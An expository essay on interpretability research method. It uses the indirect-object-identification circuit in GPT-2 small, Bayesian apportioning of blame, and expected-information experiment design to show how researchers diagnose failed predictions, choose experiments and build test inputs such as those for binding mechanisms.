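Inside the circuit, most heads changed by no more than about 0.05. Only S-Inhibition head 8.6 deviated significantly on both kinds of prompt. In the full model, several more heads changed, including the name movers. So repeating Mary affected the model far more than it affected the circuit.

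They then looked at head 8.6 on DoubleIO. At the final "to", this head should attend to the second "John", but in the full model it split its attention about evenly between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attended more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary".

The same pattern appeared earlier in the network. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9, and the earlier duplicate-token head 3.0, treated the two names about equally in the full model but favoured the correct one in the circuit. Head 3.0 was the earliest place where the circuit and the model clearly differed.

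The cause was the ablation. In an ordinary IOI sentence, the second "John" is the only repeated name, so the published circuit includes paths to the duplicate-token heads only from that token. On a DoubleIO sentence, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit removes the signal from the second "Mary". The S-Inhibition heads can then detect only John's repetition, so they suppress John, and the name movers output "Mary". The same thing would happen however often "Mary" was repeated, because the circuit has no access to the repeats. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after their label for the subject's second mention.

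The false assumption was therefore that paths that don't matter on ordinary IOI sentences don't matter on the new ones either. That assumption came from evaluating the same list of paths on different prompts, and Wang and colleagues never claimed it was true.

If this diagnosis is right, restoring the paths from the extra "Mary" should bring the circuit's score down to the model's. Nainani and colleagues tried this for DoubleIO by adding ten edges from the second "Mary", running through the three duplicate-token heads and the two previous-token heads. For TripleIO, they added the same ten edges and ten more from the third "Mary". Restoring paths from the first "Mary" made little difference.

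| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | With restored paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.621 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 0.974 |

The TripleIO result is strong evidence for the diagnosis, since the circuit's error shrank from 1.95 to 0.25. The DoubleIO result is weaker evidence than its faithfulness score suggests. Faithfulness went from 1.285 to 0.765, but the raw error shrank only from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low. The restored paths push in the right direction, but something else that helps the model choose Mary is probably still missing.

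### What survived

Restoring paths to the old circuit can't reveal heads outside it, so Nainani and colleagues repeated the original search on the new prompts, testing every head in the model. The DoubleIO and TripleIO circuits they found use the same 26 heads as the original and keep all 110 of its edges. DoubleIO adds 10 edges, for an edge overlap of 92%, and TripleIO adds 20, for an overlap of 85%.

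The list of heads was still correct for the new prompts, and so were most of their roles. The S-Inhibition heads have a broader role than their name implies because they can suppress either repeated name, so Nainani and colleagues call them Inhibition heads. The list of edges was incomplete for the new prompts. The rule "remove any name that occurs more than once" failed, and nobody has a full replacement yet.

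S-Inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 may be part of the explanation. Even in the full model, they attend mostly to the second "John" on DoubleIO prompts, which would help the model pick Mary. Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit also do better when Mary is named before John. Nainani and colleagues trace this to head 2.2, a previous-token head that attends mainly to whichever name comes first.

It isn't clear how head 2.2 could produce that effect. If the head attends more to Mary when she comes first, it should strengthen the signal that Mary is repeated and make the model less likely to answer "Mary". Nainani and colleagues leave the details to future work. The order effect itself has some independent support. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and found that GPT-2's circuits depend strongly on the order of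 the two roles, while Pythia's depend more on the wording.

### The same fault on ordinary sentences

S2 Hacking can't occur on ordinary IOI sentences, because only one name is repeated, but a similar fault can. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the 884 out of 100,000 ordinary IOI sentences for which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name. With averages in place of all other heads, the published circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those that it got wrong. On the rest of the model's mistakes, the circuit gave the right answer.

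This hardly affects the logit difference, since mistakes occur on under 1% of the sentences. Zhang and colleagues then searched for omitted heads that would reproduce the mistakes, and selected 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On 26,000 new sentences, including 225 mistakes, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the mistakes, compared with 14.2% for the original. Agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reproduced 20.4%.

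Many of the mistakes depended on the object in the sentence, such as a bone, which has no role in the published algorithm. Zhang and colleagues took 137 mistakes that only the extended circuit reproduced, and replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then gave the right name in 107 cases. In most of those, the object had influenced the answer through the S-Inhibition heads.

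Whether this is a fault in the circuit claim or in the evaluation depends on what the claim covers, so researchers should decide that first. If the claim is about how GPT-2 small gets IOI sentences right, 26 heads may be enough, and the evaluation never tested anything else. If the claim is about what the model does on IOI sentences, right or wrong, the list of components is incomplete.

### Apportioning blame with probabilities

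Jon Dorling, a philosopher of science, proposed using Bayes' theorem to find which part of a claim failed. The researcher assigns a probability to each part before seeing the result, estimates how likely the result would be if that part were true or false, and calculates the new probabilities.

Here is how it could work for the circuit outscoring the model on DoubleIO, using illustrative numbers. Suppose that, before the test, a researcher gives the algorithm a 0.7 chance of being right and the evaluation a 0.5 chance of being sound, and treats the two as independent. If both hold, the circuit should have no preference between the names, so it is very unlikely to outscore the model (0.02). If the evaluation is unsound, the circuit has an even chance of outscoring the model whether or not the algorithm is right (0.5). If the evaluation is sound and the algorithm is wrong, the circuit might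 outscore the model because it contains an unknown mechanism that the rest of the model interferes with, but this is unlikely (0.1).

| Algorithm right? | Evaluation sound? | Prior | Chance of the anomaly | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.075 |
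| **Total** | | **1** | | **0.272** |

To get the new probability of each part, add up the rows in which it holds and divide by the total:

$$P(\text{algorithm right}) = \frac{0.007 + 0.175}{0.272} \approx 0.67$$

$$P(\text{evaluation sound}) = \frac{0.007 + 0.015}{0.272} \approx 0.08$$

The probability that the algorithm is right barely changes, from 0.70 to 0.67, while the probability that the evaluation is sound drops from 0.50 to 0.08. This update leaves out the other anomaly, the model's preference for Mary, which has nothing to do with the evaluation. If that preference is ten times as likely when the algorithm is wrong as when it is right, including it lowers the algorithm's probability from 0.67 to about 0.17.

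Dorling's own example was the moon, which seemed to be speeding up by more than Newton's theory could explain. The calculation assumed that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were negligible. Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior of 0.9 and the assumption about friction a prior of 0.6. He judged that only about 2% of the rivals to Newton's theory, weighted by probability, would predict such an effect. After the observation, the theory's probability was 0.897 and the assumption's was 0.003, which fits how astronomers reacted.

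Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, criticizes this Bayesian approach in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (1996). She calls it a homework problem in which you are told what the scientists blamed and have to find probabilities that lead to the same conclusion. If all the numbers for the theory and the assumption were swapped, the same arithmetic would put the blame on the theory. On this view, the approach turns Duhem's problem into the problem of justifying the probabilities.

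Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, swapped only the priors, giving Newton's theory 0.6 and the assumption 0.9. The theory's probability fell slightly, to 0.56, and the assumption's still fell sharply, to 0.067. Dorling concluded that the priors matter much less than how well the alternatives to each part explain the result.

The IOI example behaves the same way. With the two priors swapped, the algorithm's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.43 and the evaluation's from 0.70 to 0.22, so the evaluation still takes most of the blame. If we instead keep the original priors and swap the 0.5 in the second row with the 0.1 in the third, the algorithm's probability falls from 0.70 to 0.22 and the evaluation's only from 0.50 to 0.43, so the algorithm takes most of the blame. Dorling's reply therefore answers the complaint about priors, at least for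 moderate ones, but not Mayo's broader complaint, because the researcher still has to justify the chances of the anomaly.

Those are at least easier to measure. Dietrich and Honenberger describe a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Sober, who imagines a biologist wondering whether a cell is unstained or the microscope is faulty. The biologist can look at 100 cells known to be stained and 100 known to be unstained, and count the errors in each group. An interpretability researcher could similarly take small models with a known mechanism and count how often a correct circuit outscores its model on prompts outside its original range.

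The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Dietrich and Honenberger cite the philosopher Michael Strevens's point that a theory is often not independent of the assumptions behind the equipment used to test it. The two weren't independent in the IOI case, because the circuit's list of edges determined what the evaluation ablated.

Mayo would test each part separately instead of asking how much anyone believes it. She distinguishes between having positive evidence that an assumption is false and merely lacking good evidence that it is true. By her standard, the high DoubleIO score alone shows only that nobody had ruled out a fault in the evaluation. Tracing the deviation to head 3.0 and restoring the missing paths provided the evidence that there was one. Her approach seems right, and it suggests a limited use for the calculation, which can help a researcher decide where to look first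 but not predict what they will find.

The calculation can also help in planning a test. Strevens advises testing a theory only with auxiliary assumptions that are already highly probable, because otherwise a failure mostly discredits the assumptions. If the researcher in the example had first checked the evaluation well enough to give it a prior of 0.95, the same anomaly would have lowered the algorithm's probability from 0.70 to 0.46.

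## Choosing the experiment that best separates the rival explanations

When a prediction fails, several explanations often fit the result equally well. The researcher then has to pick one experiment from candidates that can differ a lot in how much they would reveal and how long they take. An August 2026 puzzle about the IOI circuit is small enough to work through with numbers.

### A repeated name that hardly matters

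A researcher tested whether GPT-2 small suppresses every repeated name. They took prompts like "Later, John and Mary went to Cedar Park. John gave a drink to" and changed "Cedar Park" to "Mary Park". Eight templates and 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts that differed only in that word. If the published algorithm is right, the second "Mary" should lower Mary's score about as much as the second "John" lowers John's, so the logit difference between the two names should shrink a lot.

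The average drop was only 0.23. The model preferred Mary in 95.4% of the control sentences and 94.5% of the changed ones, a difference of about one sentence in 128. The drop is probably real (p = 0.0024), but it varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.84). If the drops were roughly normally distributed, the extra "Mary" increased the model's preference for Mary in about 39% of the pairs.

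At the extra "Mary", the duplicate-token heads gave the first "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.53 to 0.57, about the same as for a repeated subject, compared with at most 0.001 in the control sentences. So these heads seemed to flag the extra "Mary" as a repeat, but this seemed to have almost no effect. The S-Inhibition heads still attended mostly to the second "John", although two of them shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary" and one didn't shift at all. The name movers still attended mostly to Mary. The researcher planned to run ablations next, but first asked readers what evidence they would look for.

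At least three explanations fit these results:

- **Not read:** the S-Inhibition heads don't pick up the flag, perhaps because it sits on the name of a park.
- **Outweighed:** they pick it up, but the signal about John is much stronger.
- **Compensated:** they pick it up and weaken the name movers' support for Mary, but later heads make up for the loss.

### Multiple hypotheses and strong inference

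Writing down three explanations protects against the common mistake of becoming attached to the first one. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist T. C. Chamberlin compared this attachment to a parent's for a child. He warned that it leads researchers, without noticing, to collect the facts that support their explanation and neglect the rest. To prevent this, he advised developing every reasonable explanation from the beginning.

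The biophysicist John Platt, in *Strong Inference* (1964), turned this into a routine:

1. Write down the alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them.
3. Run it carefully enough to get a clean result.
4. Repeat with refined versions of whatever is left.

Platt thought molecular biology was advancing so fast because its researchers did this every day. After Watson and Crick proposed that DNA has two strands, for example, an obvious question was whether the strands separate when a cell divides. Meselson and Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes and found that they do. Another of Platt's examples is Joshua Lederberg, whose laboratory Darden observed 30 years later. In a paper on how antibodies form, Lederberg listed nine propositions "subject to denial" and discussed which were most vulnerable to a test. Cook's method of altering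 one sentence at a time looks a lot like the same habit.

Platt also suggested asking which hypothesis a planned experiment could disprove. This question is useful for screening experiments in interpretability, where a researcher with a new probing pipeline can train another probe in minutes and will be tempted to. Platt called such people "method-oriented" and wanted them to be "problem-oriented".

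The later paper *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?* notes that Platt's article influenced fields from ecology to psychology, but was also severely criticised for idealising certain sciences and for weaknesses in its history and philosophy. A researcher can follow Platt's routine without accepting his account of molecular biology. Duhem's problem is a more serious obstacle. An experiment rarely rules out a hypothesis outright, because an auxiliary assumption may be wrong instead, so researchers need a way to count results that only make a hypothesis less likely.

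### The cost of finding out

Platt wanted scientists to get as much information per unit of time as they could, but he gave no way to calculate that rate. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had already treated the choice of what to investigate as an economic problem. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes Peirce's 1879 note as an economic model of how to select research projects. The choice matters because, as Peirce observed in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), disproving a single hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives.

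*Economy of Research* argues that each further gain in precision adds less value and takes more resources. A researcher should therefore start with the study that adds the most value for the resources used, and continue it only until another would add as much. In the matched-pair test, the standard error of the average drop is $0.84/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.07$. Halving it would take four times as many pairs and would hardly help to separate the three explanations, so collecting more of the same data is a poor use of resources.

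In a 1902 draft of *On the Economics of Research*, Peirce also recommended first testing the hypothesis that would be easiest to disprove if it were false, even if it is much less attractive on other grounds. He preferred to start with crude questions rather than precise ones. Before fitting a polynomial to data, a scientist should ask whether the curve has a constant term, then whether it grows without limit, and so on. An interpretability researcher could likewise check whether the S-Inhibition heads' output changes at all before measuring by how much.

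This advice is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much extra time a researcher should spend on a more informative experiment. To decide that, they need to quantify how much they would learn from an experiment.

### Expected information

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a number in 1956, based on Claude Shannon's information theory. He intended it for experiments meant to learn about the world rather than to reach a decision. According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley's argument didn't come from decision theory, but José Bernardo gave a decision-theoretic justification in 1979.

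*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) gives several equivalent forms of the measure. The easiest to use here starts from uncertainty about the result. For an experiment with a yes-or-no result and rival explanations $R_1, R_2, \dots$, the expected information is

$$I = H(p) - \sum_i P(R_i)\,H(p_i)$$

where $P(R_i)$ is the probability of explanation $i$ before the experiment, $p_i$ is the chance of a positive result if that explanation is true, and $p$ is the overall chance of a positive result. $H$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

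$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a result that is certain in advance has zero.

The first term in the formula for $I$ is how unsure the researcher is about the result. The second is how unsure they would still be, on average, if they knew which explanation was true. Subtracting it removes the uncertainty that comes from noise. For example, a coin toss is unpredictable but reveals nothing about GPT-2, and the formula gives it zero bits because it is equally unpredictable under every explanation.

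Ginebra (2007) notes in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* that researchers usually set costs aside when they choose experiments by a measure of information, and that they don't all agree on what counts as a valid measure. A simple way to address Peirce's concern is to divide Lindley's measure by the hours an experiment takes.

### Four candidate experiments

Suppose the researcher gives "not read" a probability of 0.5, "outweighed" 0.3 and "compensated" 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, but the attention patterns somewhat support their order. Most of the S-Inhibition heads' attention stayed on "John", which fits "not read", and the name movers' continued attention to "Mary" counts somewhat against "compensated".

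They are considering one experiment of each kind:

- **Move the extra name (new inputs).** Take "Mary" out of the park's name and put it in its own sentence, such as "Mary was happy". A positive result is a much larger drop in the logit difference, say more than 1. That is likely if the S-Inhibition heads failed to read the flag only because of where it was.
- **Probe for "repeated name".** Train a classifier on the activations at the extra "Mary". A positive result is a high score.
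- **Patch the S-Inhibition heads.** Save their outputs from the "Mary Park" sentence, put them into the run on "Cedar Park", and measure what the name movers themselves add to the logit difference. A positive result is a sharp fall in that contribution. Later heads can hide such a fall in the model's final answer, but not in this measurement.
- **Ablate the backup heads.** A positive result is a wider gap between the "Mary Park" and "Cedar Park" sentences, which would mean that those heads had been hiding part of the effect.

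The table gives the chance of a positive result under each explanation, along with the time each experiment would take.

| Experiment | Not read | Outweighed | Compensated | Hours | Bits | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the extra name | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Probe for "repeated name" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch the S-Inhibition heads | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
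| Ablate the backup heads | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Here is the full calculation for moving the name. The overall chance of a positive result is

$$p = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.55$$

This is close to even, so the uncertainty about the result is almost a full bit:

$$H(0.55) = -0.55\log_2 0.55 - 0.45\log_2 0.45 \approx 0.993$$

The same formula gives $H(0.8) \approx 0.722$ and $H(0.3) \approx 0.881$, so the average uncertainty under the three explanations is

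$$0.5 \times 0.722 + 0.3 \times 0.881 + 0.2 \times 0.881 \approx 0.802$$

The expected information is the difference, $0.993 - 0.802 \approx 0.19$ bits. The researcher's initial uncertainty about the three explanations is 1.49 bits, so on average this experiment would remove about an eighth of it.

The probe can't separate the three explanations because, in all of them, the duplicate-token heads flag the extra "Mary". The explanations differ only in what happens afterwards. The chance of a high score is 0.95 whichever one is true, so both terms in the formula equal 0.29 and their difference is zero. After two hours, the researcher would probably have a clear positive result, but the probabilities of the three explanations would be the same as before.

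Ablating the backup heads is the most informative single experiment, but moving the name gives about three times as much information per hour. In four hours, the researcher could both move the name and patch the S-Inhibition heads, which would yield about 0.48 bits, compared with 0.36 bits from six hours of ablation. The 0.48 figure assumes that the two results are independent once you know which explanation is true. The two experiments also complement each other, because moving the name helps to separate "not read" from the other two explanations, while patching mainly tests "compensated".

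None of the four experiments would exclude a hypothesis outright, as Platt's standard requires, though some outcomes would come close. A negative result from patching would lower the probability of "compensated" from 0.2 to about 0.03, but a negative result from moving the name would lower the probability of "not read" only from 0.5 to 0.22.

### An answer already in the literature

The best experiment on this list may take a few minutes rather than an hour, because Wang and colleagues did something very similar in 2022. Their extra sentence about Mary cut the logit difference by more than 2 and raised the share of cases in which the model preferred John from 0.7% to 23.4%. With an extra sentence about John instead, that share was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. They also noticed that, with the extra sentence about Mary, the S-Inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as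 well as the second "John".

If the researcher counts this as a positive result, the probabilities become 0.73 for "not read", 0.16 for "outweighed" and 0.11 for "compensated". Patching would then yield 0.22 bits in three hours and ablation 0.23 bits in six, so patching should come next.

That update is probably a bit too large. The 2022 sentences came from different templates, and moving "Mary" out of the park's name also makes it a person's name again. Repeating the test with the same 16 pairs of names would take about an hour and remove the difference in templates, but it wouldn't show whether the word's position or its meaning matters more.

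### Rivals missing from the list

The formula compares only the explanations that somebody has written down. In the August test, the negative name movers shifted their attention towards the extra "Mary" much more than the name movers did, and the researcher had no explanation for it. Negative name movers lower the score of any name they attend to, so if the shift raised their total attention to "Mary", it could have caused some or all of the 0.23 drop, regardless of what the S-Inhibition heads were doing. None of the three explanations includes this possibility.

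Adding a missing explanation can also change how much an experiment is expected to reveal. The duplicate-token heads attend to the first "Mary", but attention alone doesn't show that they write a usable flag. Wang and colleagues say they didn't have time to examine these heads' weights to confirm what the heads copy. Suppose the researcher adds a fourth explanation, "the heads write no usable flag", with a probability of 0.1, and reduces the other three probabilities in proportion. If the probe has a 0.2 chance of a high score under the new explanation, the expected information from the probe rises from zero to 0.21 bits, slightly more than moving the name offered with the original three explanations.

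It therefore helps to ask, before discarding an experiment, what an unexpected result would mean. Under each of the three original explanations, the probe had a 5% chance of failing. A failure wouldn't have helped to choose between them, but it would have been a strong hint that the list of explanations was incomplete or that something was wrong with the probe.

The calculation also assumes that exactly one explanation is true, which Chamberlin thought was often false. Geologists had argued about whether rivers, glaciers or a sinking crust formed the basins of the Great Lakes. He believed that all three had contributed, and the open question was how much each had done. More than one explanation could easily be true here too, since one S-Inhibition head ignored the extra "Mary" while two others shifted towards it. "Not read" might describe the first head and "outweighed" the other two.

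In that case, the researcher should replace the three explanations with quantities, such as the share of the missing effect that each head accounts for. Lindley's measure also works for quantities, but it is harder to calculate and requires more guesses.

### Guessed numbers

The table looks more precise than it is, because every chance in it is a guess. If "not read" gives moving the name a 0.5 chance of a positive result instead of 0.8, the expected information falls from 0.19 bits to 0.03, and patching becomes the best choice per hour. Even at 0.8, patching would be slightly better per hour if writing and checking the new sentences took two hours instead of one.

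The prior probabilities matter less in this example. If all three explanations start at one third, the ranking per hour stays the same, with moving the name at 0.17, patching at 0.14 and ablation at 0.08. Dorling reached a similar conclusion about apportioning blame. The researcher should therefore spend most of their effort working out what each explanation predicts. A quick pilot on ten sentences can replace some of the guesses.

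*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes a robust version of Lindley's criterion. A researcher can do a crude check by hand by assuming that each experiment's most confident positive prediction is too optimistic. If the 0.8 and the two 0.9s in the table are each lowered by 0.3, moving the name yields 0.030 bits per hour, patching 0.044 and ablation 0.025. A cautious researcher might therefore start with patching.

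Small changes reverse the order of the top two experiments, so the calculation doesn't settle which to run first. It does give a fairly robust reason to run either one before the six-hour ablation, and to skip the probe unless the researcher doubts that the flag exists.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Ranking experiments by their own expected information undervalues those that make later experiments possible. If the probe succeeds, for example, it gives the researcher a direction in the residual stream that corresponds to "repeated name". They could then remove that direction at the extra "Mary" and see whether the 0.23 drop disappears. This second experiment could be very informative, but the formula does not count that toward the probe's value.

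In principle, the researcher could fix this by calculating the expected information of whole sequences of experiments. But the number of sequences grows quickly, and each requires more guesses about results that depend on earlier results. A practical compromise is to look two steps ahead only when considering the few experiments that produce something reusable, such as a probe direction, a set of matched sentences or working patching code. Peirce also pointed out that a fortunate discovery can provide a new means of research.

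### When to explore instead

Sometimes the researcher can't write a useful list of rival explanations. The historian of science Friedrich Steinle uses the term exploratory experimentation for work that varies many conditions to find out which matter, typically in a field that still lacks settled concepts. Such an experiment doesn't have to test a particular hypothesis.

In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda distinguishes three ways of working. In the first, he has a guess about a model and looks for evidence that would confirm it. In the second, which he calls red-teaming, he worries that he is fooling himself and tries to break his own hypothesis. In the third, "trying to gain surface area", he is confused and doesn't know where to start, so he plots things and follows whatever makes him curious. He says the third has been the most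 productive for him.

A list of candidate explanations can leave out the right one. Nanda, for example, studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network represented numbers as rotations around a circle and combined them with trigonometric identities, which Nanda hadn't expected. If he had begun by assigning probabilities to the algorithms he considered plausible, the right one probably wouldn't have been among them.

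A tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, revisits the IOI circuit and explicitly sacrifices rigour to find suggestive evidence quickly. An afternoon of similar exploration on a new circuit could show which rival explanations are worth listing.

Nanda bases this preference only on his own recollection, and people tend to remember the curious plots that led somewhere better than the many that didn't. He also gives the best argument against pure exploration. He says that noticing surprises is one of the most productive parts of research, but that it's hard to be surprised if you have no idea what is going on. He would like researchers to be able to come up with several hypotheses in five minutes, while accepting that all of them are probably wrong.

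Platt was harsher about open-ended work and complained of scientists who survey forever, but he left room for a survey in a new area. His advice there was to see how quickly one can get from the general survey to sharper inferences. One of his heroes, Wilhelm Röntgen, identified 17 major properties of X-rays within eight weeks of discovering them, which looks at least as much like exploration as like testing written hypotheses against each other.

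Exploration is the better choice when the researcher can't name two explanations that predict different results, or when a result is unlikely under every explanation on the list. It is also worthwhile when the data already exist. In the August test, the researcher could sort the 128 pairs by the size of the drop and read the sentences at both ends. The drops have a standard deviation of 0.84, so the sentences at each end may have something in common, such as a template or kind of place. This would take perhaps half an hour, which is a reasonable limit to set in advance. Any pattern needs a test on new sentences, because 128 pairs allow so many possible patterns that some will appear by chance.

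## When to build new inputs

New prompts take little time to write and run, so researchers often try them first. They help only if the rival explanations disagree about what the model will do with them. Three signs suggest that a researcher needs inputs nobody has tried yet:

- All the evidence for the claim comes from one template or one source of text.
- The rival explanations predict the same output on every input so far.
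- The prediction fails on some inputs and holds on others.

### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the classic warning about relying on one source of text. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can summarise a sentence as 768 numbers, called neurons, and researchers hoped that some of them would each stand for a recognisable concept. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and read the ones with the highest values for neuron 221. These questions were about the meaning of particular songs. When they used passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. When they used sentences from novels, the top ones described characters pulling things out of coats and briefcases.

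Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four corpora. Annotators agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random mixtures of neurons and 80% of those for single neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each corpus fills its own region of the space, and sentences that are close together tend to resemble each other. The top sentences from one corpus are often neighbours, so they look alike even if the neuron doesn't encode what they have in common. For 1.9% of the neuron–word pairs tested, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four corpora as the neuron's value rose. Within a single corpus the share was 23% to 30%, so most such relationships didn't hold in all four. The researchers recommend testing every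 interpretation on several datasets.

When a neuron has several meanings, researchers now usually explain this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) describes a common response, which is to train a sparse autoencoder. This second network re-expresses the activations as a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

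This hasn't removed the dependence on data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a loop in which the choice of dataset biases the features, people read too much into them, and the resulting claims influence the choice of the next dataset. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues that training on broad text gives generic and inconsistent features, and recommends training on one domain at a time. That may well give cleaner features, but the evidence then covers only that domain.

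### Order or position?

Sometimes two explanations agree on all the data because the template makes two properties vary together. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models lists of seven items, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M", and then asked what one box contains. They found a direction in Llama2-7B's activations that tracks a box's place in the list. Moving the activation for Box Z along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", then to "map" and so on down the list.

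But a box later in the list also sits at a later token, so the direction could have encoded either list order or token position. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifts every token in the list without changing the order. The direction's values still correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the filler.

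Filler at the front moves all the boxes by the same amount, so it rules out only absolute position as the explanation. Another dataset had extra clauses that put boxes from different places in the list at the same token position. The direction still separated these boxes by their order in the list.

### When longer lists weaken the evidence

These experiments test binding, which is connecting things that belong together in a text so that the model can retrieve one from the other. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", the model has to connect "pie" with "Ann". Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models attach a matching tag to the members of each pair. Later work suggested that the tag encodes order. Under this positional mechanism, a model finds "Ann" by working out that the question concerns the second pair and retrieving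 the name from that pair.

The evidence from very short texts is strong. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The right answer was "coffee" in the first story and "tea" in the second. Patching an activation from the second story into the first, in the middle layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, made the model answer "beer", the drink in the first story that occupied the same place as "tea" in the second.

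With seven items, researchers still found a positional mechanism, but position alone predicted the effects of patching poorly. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, took this as a reason to test much longer lists and to look for other mechanisms that might be at work. They considered three:

- **Positional:** the model stores the place of the pair in question and fetches the answer from that place.
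- **Lexical:** it stores the word in the question, such as "Ann", and fetches whatever goes with that word.
- **Reflexive:** it stores a pointer to the answer word itself and follows the pointer to where that word occurs in the text.

The reflexive mechanism is useful because a transformer processes text from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the activations at "Tim" can't contain anything about "tea", which comes later, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". It can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at "tea", retrieve that pointer when the question mentions tea, and follow it back to "Tim".

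### Designing the pairs

All three mechanisms produce the right answer on an ordinary list. Telling them apart requires counterfactual pairs for which each mechanism would produce a different output after patching, and none would produce the original answer. If one of them would produce the original answer, a patch that did nothing would count as evidence for that mechanism.

The original prompt from Gur-Arieh and colleagues pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. It ends with a question about what Tim loves, so the answer is "tea". The researcher patches in the final token's activation from a second prompt, taken just before the model retrieves the answer. The table shows the prediction from each mechanism for three versions of the second prompt, all with the question "What does Ann love?" The first two are simpler designs that would not have worked, and the third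 is the one in the paper.

| Second prompt | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | ale | ale | ale |
| Joe–jam, Ann–ale, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | jam | ale | ale |
| Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | jam | ale | pie |

The first version changes only the question. The patch would change the answer to "ale", which might seem to support whichever mechanism the researcher had in mind. Moving Ann to second place separates the positional mechanism from the lexical and reflexive ones, because the second pair in the original is Joe and jam. Changing Ann's food to "pie" separates the lexical mechanism from the reflexive one. The lexical mechanism looks up Ann in the original and finds "ale", while the reflexive mechanism looks for "pie".

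If the original question had also been about Pete, the model would have answered "pie" without the patch, and nobody could have distinguished the reflexive mechanism from a patch with no effect.

The example also shows why short texts were a problem. Each of the three rival mechanisms must predict a different answer, and none can predict the original answer, so this design requires at least four pairs. With two pairs, the text contains only one other answer, and several mechanisms may predict it. A binding test in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) still uses two pairs. It changes an averaged tag for "first pair" or "second pair" and counts how often the answer flips. This can show that changing the tag is enough to change the answer, but not how much the model also relies on other mechanisms.

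### Results with 20 groups

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran most of their detailed tests on gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, with lists of 20 groups. Most of their tasks have three items per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano".

The positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. The lexical mechanism mostly controlled the answer instead when the question asked for the last item in a group, and the reflexive mechanism did when it asked for the first. Many of the answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups close to the one the positional mechanism pointed to. The model seems to represent a group's position only roughly in the middle of the list.

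They then combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

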